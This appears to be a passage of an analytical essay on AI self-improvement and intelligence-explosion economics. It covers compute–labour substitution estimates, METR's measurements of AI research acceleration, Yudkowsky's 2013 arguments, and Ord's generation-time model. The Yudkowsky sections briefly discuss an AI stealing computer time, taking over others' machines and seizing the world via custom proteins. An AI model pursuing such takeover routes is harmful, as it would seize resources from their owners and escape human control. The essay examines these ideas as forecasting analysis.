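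Whether growth then becomes explosive depends on the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, φ + λ must exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, λ is multiplied by the weight of labour before being added to φ, and the total must exceed 1. If it is below 1, research effort is capped, so φ alone must exceed 1. With φ at 0.5, λ at 0.7 and equal weights, the values for the three cases are 1.2, 0.85 and 0.5, so growth is explosive only in the first. Whitfill and Wu found φ above 1 fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI.

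The elasticity estimates are based on what companies bought. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily substitute one for the other will buy much more compute per researcher, and a company that can't will hardly change the mix. The data cover 27 firm-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. With raw compute as the input, the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which means that limited compute would not cap progress as AI researchers were added. With near-frontier experiments as the input, it was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding AI researchers without also running more near-frontier experiments would produce no extra progress.

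An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of computation halves, and companies start using six times as much of it per researcher. Use has risen much more than the price has fallen, so the elasticity is high, about 2.6. Now suppose the largest training runs also became ten times as big over the same period. A near-frontier experiment then needs ten times the computation at half the price, so it costs five times as much, and six times the computation per researcher pays for only 0.6 times as many experiments. Companies have cut back by only 40% after a fivefold price rise, as if they could hardly do without these experiments, so the elasticity is low, about 0.3.

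Whitfill and Wu did not choose between the two answers. They thought the raw-compute version had better data. But if that version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result, and instead it reversed it.

The figures for research compute are the weakest part of the study because Whitfill and Wu had no data for most companies and years. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that each company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, but the second estimate is supposed to measure how companies adjust that number. Whitfill and Wu warned that the assumption could be "badly wrong" for this reason. The second estimate's very close fit does not make it more credible, since training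 compute appears on both sides of its equation.

The one-to-three ratio is also hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of training. A wrong ratio would be harmless if the error were the same for every company and year, but it would distort the results if companies had shifted compute between experiments and training.

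Other inputs are rough too. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation with different data:

| Data | Elasticity, raw compute | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
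| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They described the pattern as the same in every check, but the last row is an exception. It prices chips differently, and the study's most optimistic result no longer holds. The elasticity is 0.89, which is below 1, so compute and labour would be complements in both versions. With equal weights, the ceiling would be about 300. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an elasticity of 1 or slightly more.

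### Measuring the limit by experiment

Whitfill and Wu planned to measure the elasticity with randomised trials. For example, a company could give randomly chosen teams different compute budgets and compare what they discover. It could also count how many methods that worked in small training runs still work in large ones, which would test Davidson's hope of extrapolating from small experiments. Only a few companies have enough chips for that.

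METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explained in July why even a simpler trial, comparing researchers with and without AI, is very hard to run accurately. It tried something more modest, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR gave AI agents a record-breaking program from March 2026, which trained the model in about 86 seconds, and continuous access to a set of H100 chips. It then looked for the budget at which people would have achieved as much for the same money, and above which they become better value than agents. It called this budget the expenditure horizon.

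Two prolific contributors suggested that a person needs about 16 hours, or $2,400, for each further 1% improvement. After spending more than $10,000 on agent runs, METR estimated expenditure horizons of $0 to $3,000. The apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but they were small compared with what people had achieved. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

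Experiments made up about 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, but the agents were short of good ideas rather than chips. METR attributed the high share to a wasteful set-up, in which the agents had the chips at all times and used them freely. It expected that cheaper experiments would not change the horizon dramatically and were unlikely to increase the largest improvement an agent could find.

That is evidence against compute being the main limit, at least for these agents on this task. But testing ideas on this task takes unusually little compute. A NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, while METR noted that a company may not know how a new pretraining method affects a frontier model until it has spent millions of dollars on compute. Some other improvements, such as cheaper ways to run a finished model, should be much easier to check.

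### What the companies report

Companies have published far more about how much AI their researchers use. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure measures running time, so there were 24.8 hours of agent activity for every eight hours of human work. Several agents often run at once, including some launched by other agents, and their hours count equally whether they fail or make a discovery.

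By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found that the value of this usage had recently doubled about once a month. By November, Udinmwen was reporting bills of up to $23,000 a day. These figures describe growth in L, but only roughly, because a dollar of AI use may replace an hour of a researcher's time or none.

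OpenAI also counted experiments per active experimenter, and in August 2026 the number was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. Use of coding agents rose over the same period, but OpenAI noted that its available compute had also grown significantly, so either could explain the record. The count also leaves out the size of each experiment, so it can't show whether researchers are running more near-frontier experiments or many more small ones. In its November update, OpenAI listed experiments as an output of research, alongside lines of code. They are an input in the production function, and doubling their number might not double what a company learns.

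OpenAI called compute a gating factor for progress, and an episode in August supports this. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its newest type of model, after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers quickly moved other work onto those chips, and a 17.2% increase for other models offset about 85% of the decline. A company with spare chips would have had less work waiting for them. But the episode does not show how much more OpenAI would have discovered with twice as many chips.

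The need for human help was also a limit. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents spent very little of their output on high-level planning. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wrote in an essay that human review of code had become its new bottleneck. The essay also described a future of full recursive self-improvement in which only compute would limit the pace. These statements are compatible because AIs that could review their own work would still have to wait for chips.

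Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quoted Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which the company's model Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may come close to automating it by the end of that year. Like OpenAI's agent-workdays, these data show who does the work but not whether research is short of chips.

Several attempts to estimate a speed-up from such figures have also focused on labour. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

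Benchmarks also show rapid gains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models were quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. METR's best-known benchmark measures the length of tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a person. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from this benchmark with OpenAI's records of real research work, and found that the extrapolations were 33 times too long at an 80% success rate. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, so benchmarks alone would greatly overstate how much cognitive labour the companies have gained.

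### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside evaluation has come closer to measuring Y, the pace of progress itself. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

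The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although it thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

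METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But training compute goes into the models themselves, while the dispute between Epoch AI and Davidson is about research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for their experiments. He used a model in which software progress is proportional to

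(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress rises by 46%, less than half as much. Tadepalli concluded that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration when research compute grows in step with labour. He infers what Anthropic did from what it had reason to do, because the company has not published figures that would show it.

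It is fair to explain what happened at Anthropic in 2026 by crediting AI with the extra chips too, since AI made them worth buying. That explanation doesn't apply to a software intelligence explosion, in which nobody can buy more chips however productive the researchers become.

The distinction also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company sets two conditions for dramatic acceleration. Progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the doubling must plausibly be due to automated research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, but Tadepalli's argument gives reason to doubt that the second condition has been met.

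METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The evidence behind this would be the most useful for the compute dispute, but Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers, which suggests that the company sees its research know-how as part of its lead.

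Even complete data from 2026 might not reveal a ceiling, because the rows of the earlier table barely differ when labour has grown only a little. With equal weights, if AI has doubled a company's effective cognitive labour while research compute has stayed the same, the pace of progress rises by a factor of 1.41 for r = 0, 1.40 for r = −0.2 and 1.38 for r = −0.4. With four times the labour, the factors are 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is far too wide to distinguish these values of r, so a doubled pace is compatible with either a ceiling of 6 or no ceiling. That pace is harder to reconcile with an elasticity of zero, Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic result, unless Anthropic could also run many more near-frontier experiments than before.

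Better evidence of how well AI labour can replace compute may come when the leading companies' chip supply grows more slowly. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The top companies can therefore still expand faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it, and their research compute can grow along with their AI workforce. Once they hold most of the chips, they can expand only as fast as factories make new ones. If their AI workforces keep doubling every few months after that, labour will far outgrow compute for the first time, and the pace of progress will show how well it can substitute.

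## Yudkowsky in 2013: serial time, slow instruments and chip factories

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued from evolution, chess, the chip industry and the history of science because he had no company figures to draw on. He had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. In his online announcement of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he described the 40,000-word paper as "some initial steps" on the question of whether the process dies out or blows up when an AI puts its thinking into improving its own thinking. The paper deals more fully with serial time and slow physical work than any other text of the period, and Yudkowsky himself raised many of the best objections to his conclusion.

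### Prompt and delayed neutrons

Yudkowsky began with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called k. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. For an AI, k is the return on reinvested thinking, or how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky added that he was starting with a simple process before a complicated one, not arguing by analogy.

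Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. They grew this slowly because about 0.6% of them were "delayed", released by the later decay of the fragments. The "prompt" neutrons, which appear at once, had a k of only 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction by themselves. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. A small share of slow steps can therefore keep a whole reaction gradual, provided the reaction can't sustain itself without them.

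Yudkowsky used k to separate three outcomes. If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up growth across the whole economy, a view he attributed to the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in a long debate on the subject. If the prompt k is well above 1, there is an intelligence explosion, because the AI can reinvest its gains quickly without first building a chip factory.

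An invented example shows how strongly the growth rate depends on the prompt part of k. Suppose each unit of improvement leads to 0.9 further units through better code a week later, and 0.3 units through new chips two years later. Total k is 1.2, and the flow of improvements doubles about every 16 months. If better code returned 1.1 units instead, the flow would double about every seven weeks, and cancelling the new chips would make no noticeable difference.

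Yudkowsky had used the reactor analogy in earlier blog posts, and *Why AI may not foom*, a 2012 reply, objected that it gives little idea of the time scale. Neutrons produce more neutrons in a fraction of a second, but that is no reason to expect AI to improve itself as quickly. The reply also questioned whether insights must either multiply or die out, since a mind that runs out of them can fall back on a slower search. The objection about time is fair, and in the 2013 report the period before superintelligence could last anywhere from seconds to years.

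Another problem with the comparison is that prompt and delayed neutrons do the same job, so enough of one kind makes the other unnecessary, while thinking and testing are often two steps in the same improvement. A new, untested training method is still a guess, however quickly an AI came up with it. If every useful improvement needs a slow test, none of the return is prompt, and k can be far above 1 without producing anything sudden.

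### Serial causal depth

Yudkowsky wrote that time, as an economic resource, is "the ability for events to happen one after another", which he called serial causal depth. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before the discovery of electricity. He thought the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mainly because of a long chain of such discoveries, which extra people could not easily have made in parallel.

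Brains are shallow in this sense because a neuron can fire only about a hundred times a second. Anything a person does in a second therefore takes at most about a hundred steps in a row, even with billions of neurons working in parallel. Computers are far deeper. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, with a remark every five seconds, the conversation would be about a trillion remarks long. A processor from 2013 performs a hundred times as many steps in a day.

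An AI can't devote all of this depth to thinking, because its experiments also use some of it. If a 90-day training run updates a model a million times, each update takes nearly eight seconds and can't start until the previous one finishes.

Yudkowsky's example from industry was Intel, which had not hired twice as many researchers to bring out new chips twice as fast. This would have been expensive, since research already took about 17% of sales, but he thought it was possible. He inferred that Intel expected its largest returns from discoveries that depend on current ones. If the company had thought its researchers could find everything worth finding in one more generation, it would have planned to cut the research budget afterwards. Carl Shulman suggested in a comment on a draft that Intel may also wait because it expects to build on discoveries made elsewhere.

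Intel also has to earn back the cost of each factory, and it would have half as long to do so if new chips came out twice as often. The company's behaviour is therefore weak evidence about serial depth, and even weaker evidence about AI, because it doesn't show what the serial steps consist of. Faster minds would shorten the steps that consist of thinking, but not the weeks that each test chip spends in a factory.

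### Why more scientists do not mean more science

Yudkowsky thought that science improves a great deal with extra time and hardly at all with extra people. He could see no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the number of scientists had grown enormously. He admitted that this was an impression and that he was far removed from most fields.

He considered two explanations that are charitable to scientists. Problems might be getting harder about as fast as fields add people, or discoveries might have to be made in sequence, which leaves the extra people with little to do. His other explanations blamed human institutions. Older scientists defend their theories until they retire. An organisation may have room for only a few "heroes", so other talented people stop trying. Universities know how to produce doctorates and papers, but the skill of doing real science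 passes from teacher to student in a few places that politicians can't identify.

Yudkowsky preferred to blame the institutions, partly because the alternative seemed to require a coincidence. Intel can plan its hiring to keep pace with harder problems, but a scientific field takes whatever money it can get, and he couldn't see what would keep its funding in step with the difficulty of its problems. He also noted that a ten-person startup often seems about as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand. A single AI spreading onto more hardware would have no careers to protect or committees to persuade. It could also copy a skill or a train of thought directly, while people have to explain theirs in words.

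Yudkowsky's main example of how badly people combine their thinking was a 1999 chess game. Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who discussed and voted on their moves over the internet, with several strong young players advising them. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, and agreed that this made the example substantially weaker.

The balance he found puzzling needs no planner. In the growth model described earlier, where progress depends on R^λ / A^β, let the research workforce R grow by a fraction n each year. If technology A advances too fast, problems get harder faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows. If it advances too slowly, the workforce gains on the problems, and progress speeds up. The pace therefore settles where the two effects cancel:

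g = λn / β

With λ at 0.8, β at 1 and a workforce growing 5% a year, progress settles at 4% a year, regardless of the politics of funding. Harder problems would therefore be enough to explain why progress stays steady as the number of scientists grows. The startups are poor evidence too, because people remember the ones that succeeded. The institutions surely do waste a lot of talent, but these points remove the main reason for thinking that problems are not getting harder.

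Yudkowsky wrote that if he is wrong and either of the kinder explanations is right, AIs that expand onto new hardware would do little better than human scientists working in parallel. That would make copying much less valuable and reduce what an AI gains by taking over other people's computers. If discoveries have to follow one another, thinking faster would still help wherever the steps consist of thinking.

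If problems get harder instead, an AI workforce might grow faster than the difficulty does. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, Shulman noted that the research effort behind chips rose 18-fold while computing power rose about a millionfold. That is roughly four doublings of effort for twenty doublings of computing power. If the computers had been doing the research, they could easily have supplied the extra effort. But this counts only workers, not the machines they test their ideas on, and it assumes that factories keep turning each new design into chips.

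Yudkowsky still held the same view of institutions in 2017, when he wrote MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. Chollet, a well-known AI engineer, had called an intelligence explosion impossible and described scientific progress as linear. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent progress, but attributed its linear pace to human bureaucracies "shooting themselves in the foot".

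### Slow instruments and dark laboratories

Even a perfectly organised AI needs to observe the world and act on it. Yudkowsky noted that sensors and robotic hands had improved more slowly than computers, so very fast researchers could soon be waiting for them. Particle physicists already wait for accelerators. He expected that if all astronomers thought twice as fast, they would be twice as frustrated about telescope time. At the other extreme, mathematicians are limited almost entirely by how fast they think.

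Yudkowsky answered that instruments are slow partly because people are slow. Nobody can buy a faster brain, so there has been little reason to build instruments that a brain can't keep up with. If instruments became the limit, investment would go into improving them because that would bring the highest return. As evidence that they are not the limit now, he pointed to laboratories that close overnight. Where an instrument does limit the research, as a particle accelerator does, it would be kept running while the physicists slept.

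Yudkowsky then raised an objection to his own argument, that progress may still be slow even if investment goes to better instruments, because building an instrument takes much longer than rewriting an algorithm. This delay could prevent a sudden intelligence explosion, much as delayed neutrons slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He replied that an AI able to predict protein structures by thought alone might soon have its own molecular tools. It would also start with modern equipment and vast stores of data, unlike a superintelligence stranded in the thirteenth century.

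Yudkowsky mentioned in a footnote theoretical results suggesting that a learner who can ask its own questions may learn at a fundamentally different rate from one who only sees answers to questions already asked. An AI with every published paper is the second kind of learner until it can run experiments. But Yudkowsky also thought that people infer far too little from the evidence they have.

The argument from closed laboratories is weaker than it looks. Equipment may keep running after the lights go out. Cells grow and samples dry overnight, and some biologists go home because they have nothing to do until morning. Where equipment does sit idle, that shows what limits the work at human speed, but not what would limit it at a thousand times that speed.

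Suppose a researcher needs seven hours of thought for every hour on an instrument, and so completes one experiment a day. Thinking is the limit, and the instrument is idle for 23 hours out of 24. If the researcher thinks a thousand times faster, the seven hours shrink to 25 seconds. The instrument then runs almost without a break and completes nearly 24 experiments a day. That gain is large, but only about a fortieth of the increase in thinking speed. Once thinking is more than seven times faster, instrument time takes up most of each experiment.

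By Yudkowsky's test, AI research now resembles astronomy. Data centres run day and night, and when OpenAI moved chips away from one type of model in August 2026, other projects quickly took up most of them. In his discussion of speed, however, Yudkowsky treats computing power as something an AI thinks with. The delays he describes come from robotic hands, telescopes and accelerators, and he did not consider that AI researchers might have to wait for computers.

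In a 2017 reply published by MIRI, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but use ordinary computers. He guessed that progress might become only 50 times faster, since they would have to choose smaller and quicker experiments. He thought that making the computers a thousand times faster, with the researchers unchanged, would speed up progress at most fivefold.

If progress depends on a fixed power of each input, Yudkowsky's guesses imply an exponent of about 0.57 for researchers and at most 0.23 for computing power. Tadepalli's 2026 model uses 0.55 and 0.45, which gives researchers almost the same weight but computing power about twice as much. In the earlier example of a ten-week research cycle with three weeks of waiting, a 50-fold speed-up would shorten the cycle to 1.4 days. The waiting would have to shrink about fifteenfold, so Yudkowsky's guess depends on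 small experiments teaching researchers nearly as much as large ones, which is still disputed.

### Chip factories and the interest rate

Yudkowsky had a different reason for setting chip factories aside. He wrote that a rational AI would compare its options by their interest rates, and that an investment that returns 100-fold in a year is much worse than one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. Compounded over a year, the hourly return is about 6,300-fold. A chip factory is a slow investment, so an AI would first improve its own code, then buy or steal time on existing computers. He expected it to build conventional factories only if everything else stalled before it had found a faster way to make things.

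This is a good argument about where an AI would start. But the hourly gains have to continue for more than six months before they overtake the factory's 100-fold return. If they stopped after a month, the code would be only about twice as good, and the factory would have been a much better investment. Yudkowsky agreed that gains from code would reach a ceiling, but his argument requires that ceiling to be high.

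He thought it was, because he expected AI to depend mostly on algorithms. Human brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, so he attributed most of the difference in ability to better design. He also observed that software had usually contributed more than hardware to progress in AI. He could not rule out that a large organisation would develop AI on huge amounts of hardware from the beginning. If it did, he thought, better algorithms might bring even larger gains, since they would have more hardware to run on.

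That possibility came true. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a comparison of their predictions, judges Yudkowsky "quite wrong" on this point and Hanson right. In their debate, Yudkowsky had estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human. The comparison dates the modern period of AI from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program that used graphics chips to train a much larger network than would otherwise have been possible. From then until 2020, the computing power used in machine learning doubled about every six months, which would have greatly surprised anyone who had relied on Yudkowsky's view.

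Some readers defended him in the comments. One argued that if a new model matches one ten times its size with a tenth of the training computation, much of the improvement comes from algorithms. Another thought that AI needed a lot of computing power to work at all, but that most innovation in language models came from algorithms. Epoch AI later found that some algorithms help mainly at large scale, which makes it even harder to separate the contributions of algorithms and computing power.

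Yudkowsky's later comments were mixed. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) treated a new program for the board game Go as evidence for his side. AlphaGo Zero had discarded all human knowledge of the game and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, with a simpler design than earlier versions. He wrote that AI could evidently improve very fast even without improving itself. He also noted that the program used four of Google's specialised chips, and that outsiders might be unable to copy it because they lacked such chips, the expertise, or both. Four chips were enough for the finished program to play, but generating the millions of practice games took far more hardware.

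An AI learning Go also doesn't face the limits Yudkowsky had worried about in 2013. The rules let it simulate the game perfectly, so it can experiment by playing and needs no laboratory measurements. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system, but replied that people had still needed centuries to learn it.

In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky accepted that many recent results had come from spending huge amounts on computing power, and that this might well continue. But he attributed this to "cognitive limitations of the researchers", not a basic fact about computer science. He also came to support an international ban on very large clusters of chips. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* describes this as hard to reconcile with a belief that algorithms matter most, since a ban would push researchers to find better ones. But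 it makes sense for someone who thinks people need large clusters because they haven't found anything better.

A claim about what cleverer researchers would have done is difficult to test. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* draws a reason to doubt it from the history of video games. Every few years a new generation of hardware made new algorithms worthwhile, and as a field matured, programmers used up the easy improvements. If AI works the same way, an AI that rewrites its code on today's chips will early on reach the limit of what those chips allow, and the next large gains will have to wait until a factory produces better ones.

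The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has been closer to Yudkowsky's view of where progress comes from. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected an age of research to begin in 2026. He predicted that another 100-fold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming what AI can do. Yudkowsky was wrong about how people would build capable AI, but he could still be right about what such an AI could do with the chips it runs on. It would still make sense for the AI to work on its code rather than build chip factories.

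### How long the wait looks from outside

Yudkowsky accepted that a fast AI would spend time waiting for the physical world, but disputed how long the wait would last. He found it very plausible that the AI's thinking would outrun its sensors and manipulators, at least until it had nanotechnology. He wrote that people should imagine a whole civilisation in a box with a slow internet connection, planning every action to get hold of faster tools, rather than a fast spirit trapped in a statue. He concluded that the total time spent waiting "may not seem very large from outside".

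A footnote illustrates the point with a joke about an AI that took over the world in four days and complains that it had to wait 20,000 subjective years for its custom-made proteins to arrive. This AI would think nearly two million times as fast as a person. Its thinking would take up almost none of the four days, so the takeover would last little longer than the delivery.

For the same reason, even faster thinking would hardly shorten the wait. The wait depends on how many rounds of ordering, building and testing the AI needs, and how long each one takes. Ten rounds of three days take a month, but if each round requires a new machine and lasts six months, ten rounds take five years, even for a mind two million times faster than ours. Better planning could reduce the number of rounds, but Yudkowsky did not estimate how many would remain.

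In his 2017 reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky argued that intelligent agents deliberately try to get around bottlenecks and often succeed, which is why the world economy did not run out of wheat in 1200 and stop growing. History supports this, but getting around a bottleneck has often taken generations. To conclude that the wait would be short, Yudkowsky needed a fast route from existing laboratories to new physical tools, and he relied most on a route through proteins.

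## How long each round of improvement takes: two models from 2026

The time a fast AI would spend waiting for the physical world depends partly on how short each round of work can become, but most mathematical models of self-improvement leave out the length of a round. Two researchers addressed this gap in the summer of 2026. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worked out what happens if improvements arrive in separate rounds that each take time. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, asked how many researchers can usefully work at once.

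### Growth that reaches infinity

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* begins with the usual equation. If A is some measure of an AI's capability, it improves at the rate

dA/dt = kA^r

Here k is a constant and r describes how strongly a better AI speeds up further improvement. (This r is unrelated to the one in the formula for compute and labour.) If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate, so growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, A grows without limit as a definite date approaches, so its curve has a vertical asymptote at that date.

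For example, let r be 2 and let A and k start at 1, with time in years. Then A = 1/(1 − t). Capability doubles in the first six months, reaches ten times its starting level after 0.9 years and a hundred times after 0.99 years, and becomes infinite after one year.

An exponent above 1 can come from ordinary assumptions. In the growth model used earlier, λ measures how strongly progress depends on the research workforce, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose A measures how efficiently software uses chips, AIs do all the research, and the stock of chips is fixed. The workforce then grows in proportion to A, so the exponent r equals 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. Ord called this a "labour explosion" because it produces more AI researchers but not more intelligent ones.

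*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) added a second feedback loop, in which higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors made growth infinite within six years. Ord doubted that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. A model can describe several years of rapid growth well and then break down before growth becomes infinite.

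### Separate rounds

In the equation, every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, a new model can't help design its successor until its own training is finished. Ord therefore divided the process into rounds. Aₙ is the capability after n rounds, and Tₙ, the generation time, is how long round n takes.

Suppose each round takes a year and adds A² to capability, which is the closest equivalent of the example with r = 2. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after five years. It grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite, whereas in the smooth version it became infinite within a year. Larger gains per round would not change this, because each round adds a finite amount and only a finite number of rounds fit into any period unless the rounds keep getting shorter.

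Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. Write ΔAₙ for the gain in round n. Capability reaches a vertical asymptote if and only if

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

If the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without bound, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date and carry capability past every level. Both conditions are necessary, because only finitely many rounds finish by any given date if the times add up to infinity, and no number of rounds will take capability past an upper limit if it has one.

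Ord compared two processes to show that neither condition can compensate for the other. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, has no upper limit, so there is no asymptote. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The total time is now finite and the gains still sum to infinity, so there is an asymptote at which capability becomes infinite.

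The same pair also shows that the theorem is a poor guide to speed. If A starts at 1, the process without an asymptote reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years. The process with an asymptote takes about a century to reach that level, and after ten years its capability is still less than 12 times the starting level. A forecast of the next decade depends much more on how short the rounds become and how much each one achieves than on whether the curve would eventually reach infinity.

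### Solomonoff's doublings with a minimum round

The speed explosion that Chalmers traced to Solomonoff's 1985 article is the simplest case in which both conditions hold. The doublings of computing speed take two years, one year, six months and so on, so speed grows without bound within four years. Hans Moravec later found that speed need not double each time. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and the first round takes two years, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years.

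If no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new chips, the first five rounds last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3 months. At the end of year 4, when speed would have become infinite without this minimum, it has doubled five times, so computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on, speed doubles every three months. The table gives the increase for other minimum lengths.

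| Shortest possible round | After 4 years | After 5 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite | – | – |
| 1 month | 64× | 260,000× | 1.1 billion× |
| 3 months | 32× | 512× | 8,192× |
| 1 year | 8× | 16× | 32× |
| 2 years (no speed-up) | 4× | 4× | 8× |

Any minimum time per round, however short, ends the acceleration and leaves steady exponential growth, but the speed of that growth depends on the minimum. A minimum of one year would look like an unusually good period for the chip industry, while a minimum of one month would leave people almost no time to react. Both cases assume that every round still achieves a doubling, even though the AIs in this example supply only labour and, as Ord pointed out, Moore's law has also needed more and more capital.

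### From seconds to decades

Ord thought it particularly likely that generation times have a minimum. The improvement loops he described take anywhere from seconds, for a new scaffold, to decades, for new chip lithography. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so on their own they will probably soon run out of useful changes. AI might shorten each loop by a large factor, but Ord expected every loop to have a minimum time.

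He thought an explosion might therefore go through several phases. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AIs take over the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off. In this account, the accelerating loop (step 3 of the argument for a permanent lead) lasts for a limited period, which can end long before AI reaches any limit on intelligence. This assumes that each round brings the same percentage gain. If the percentage gains grow, as in the series 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, growth keeps accelerating even with rounds of fixed length.

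The minimum is hard to estimate for AI training. Faster research would make developers choose shorter runs, as the earlier calculation of the longest worthwhile run showed. Rounds can also overlap. A company may start designing its next model while the current one is training, and researchers may already be using an early version. Ord acknowledged that some loops have no clear generations. For these, the generation time has to be an average, as it is for neutrons in a reactor.

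He did not find any of this reassuring, since even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no acceleration at all, would be dangerous.

### Why twice as many researchers may not be twice as useful

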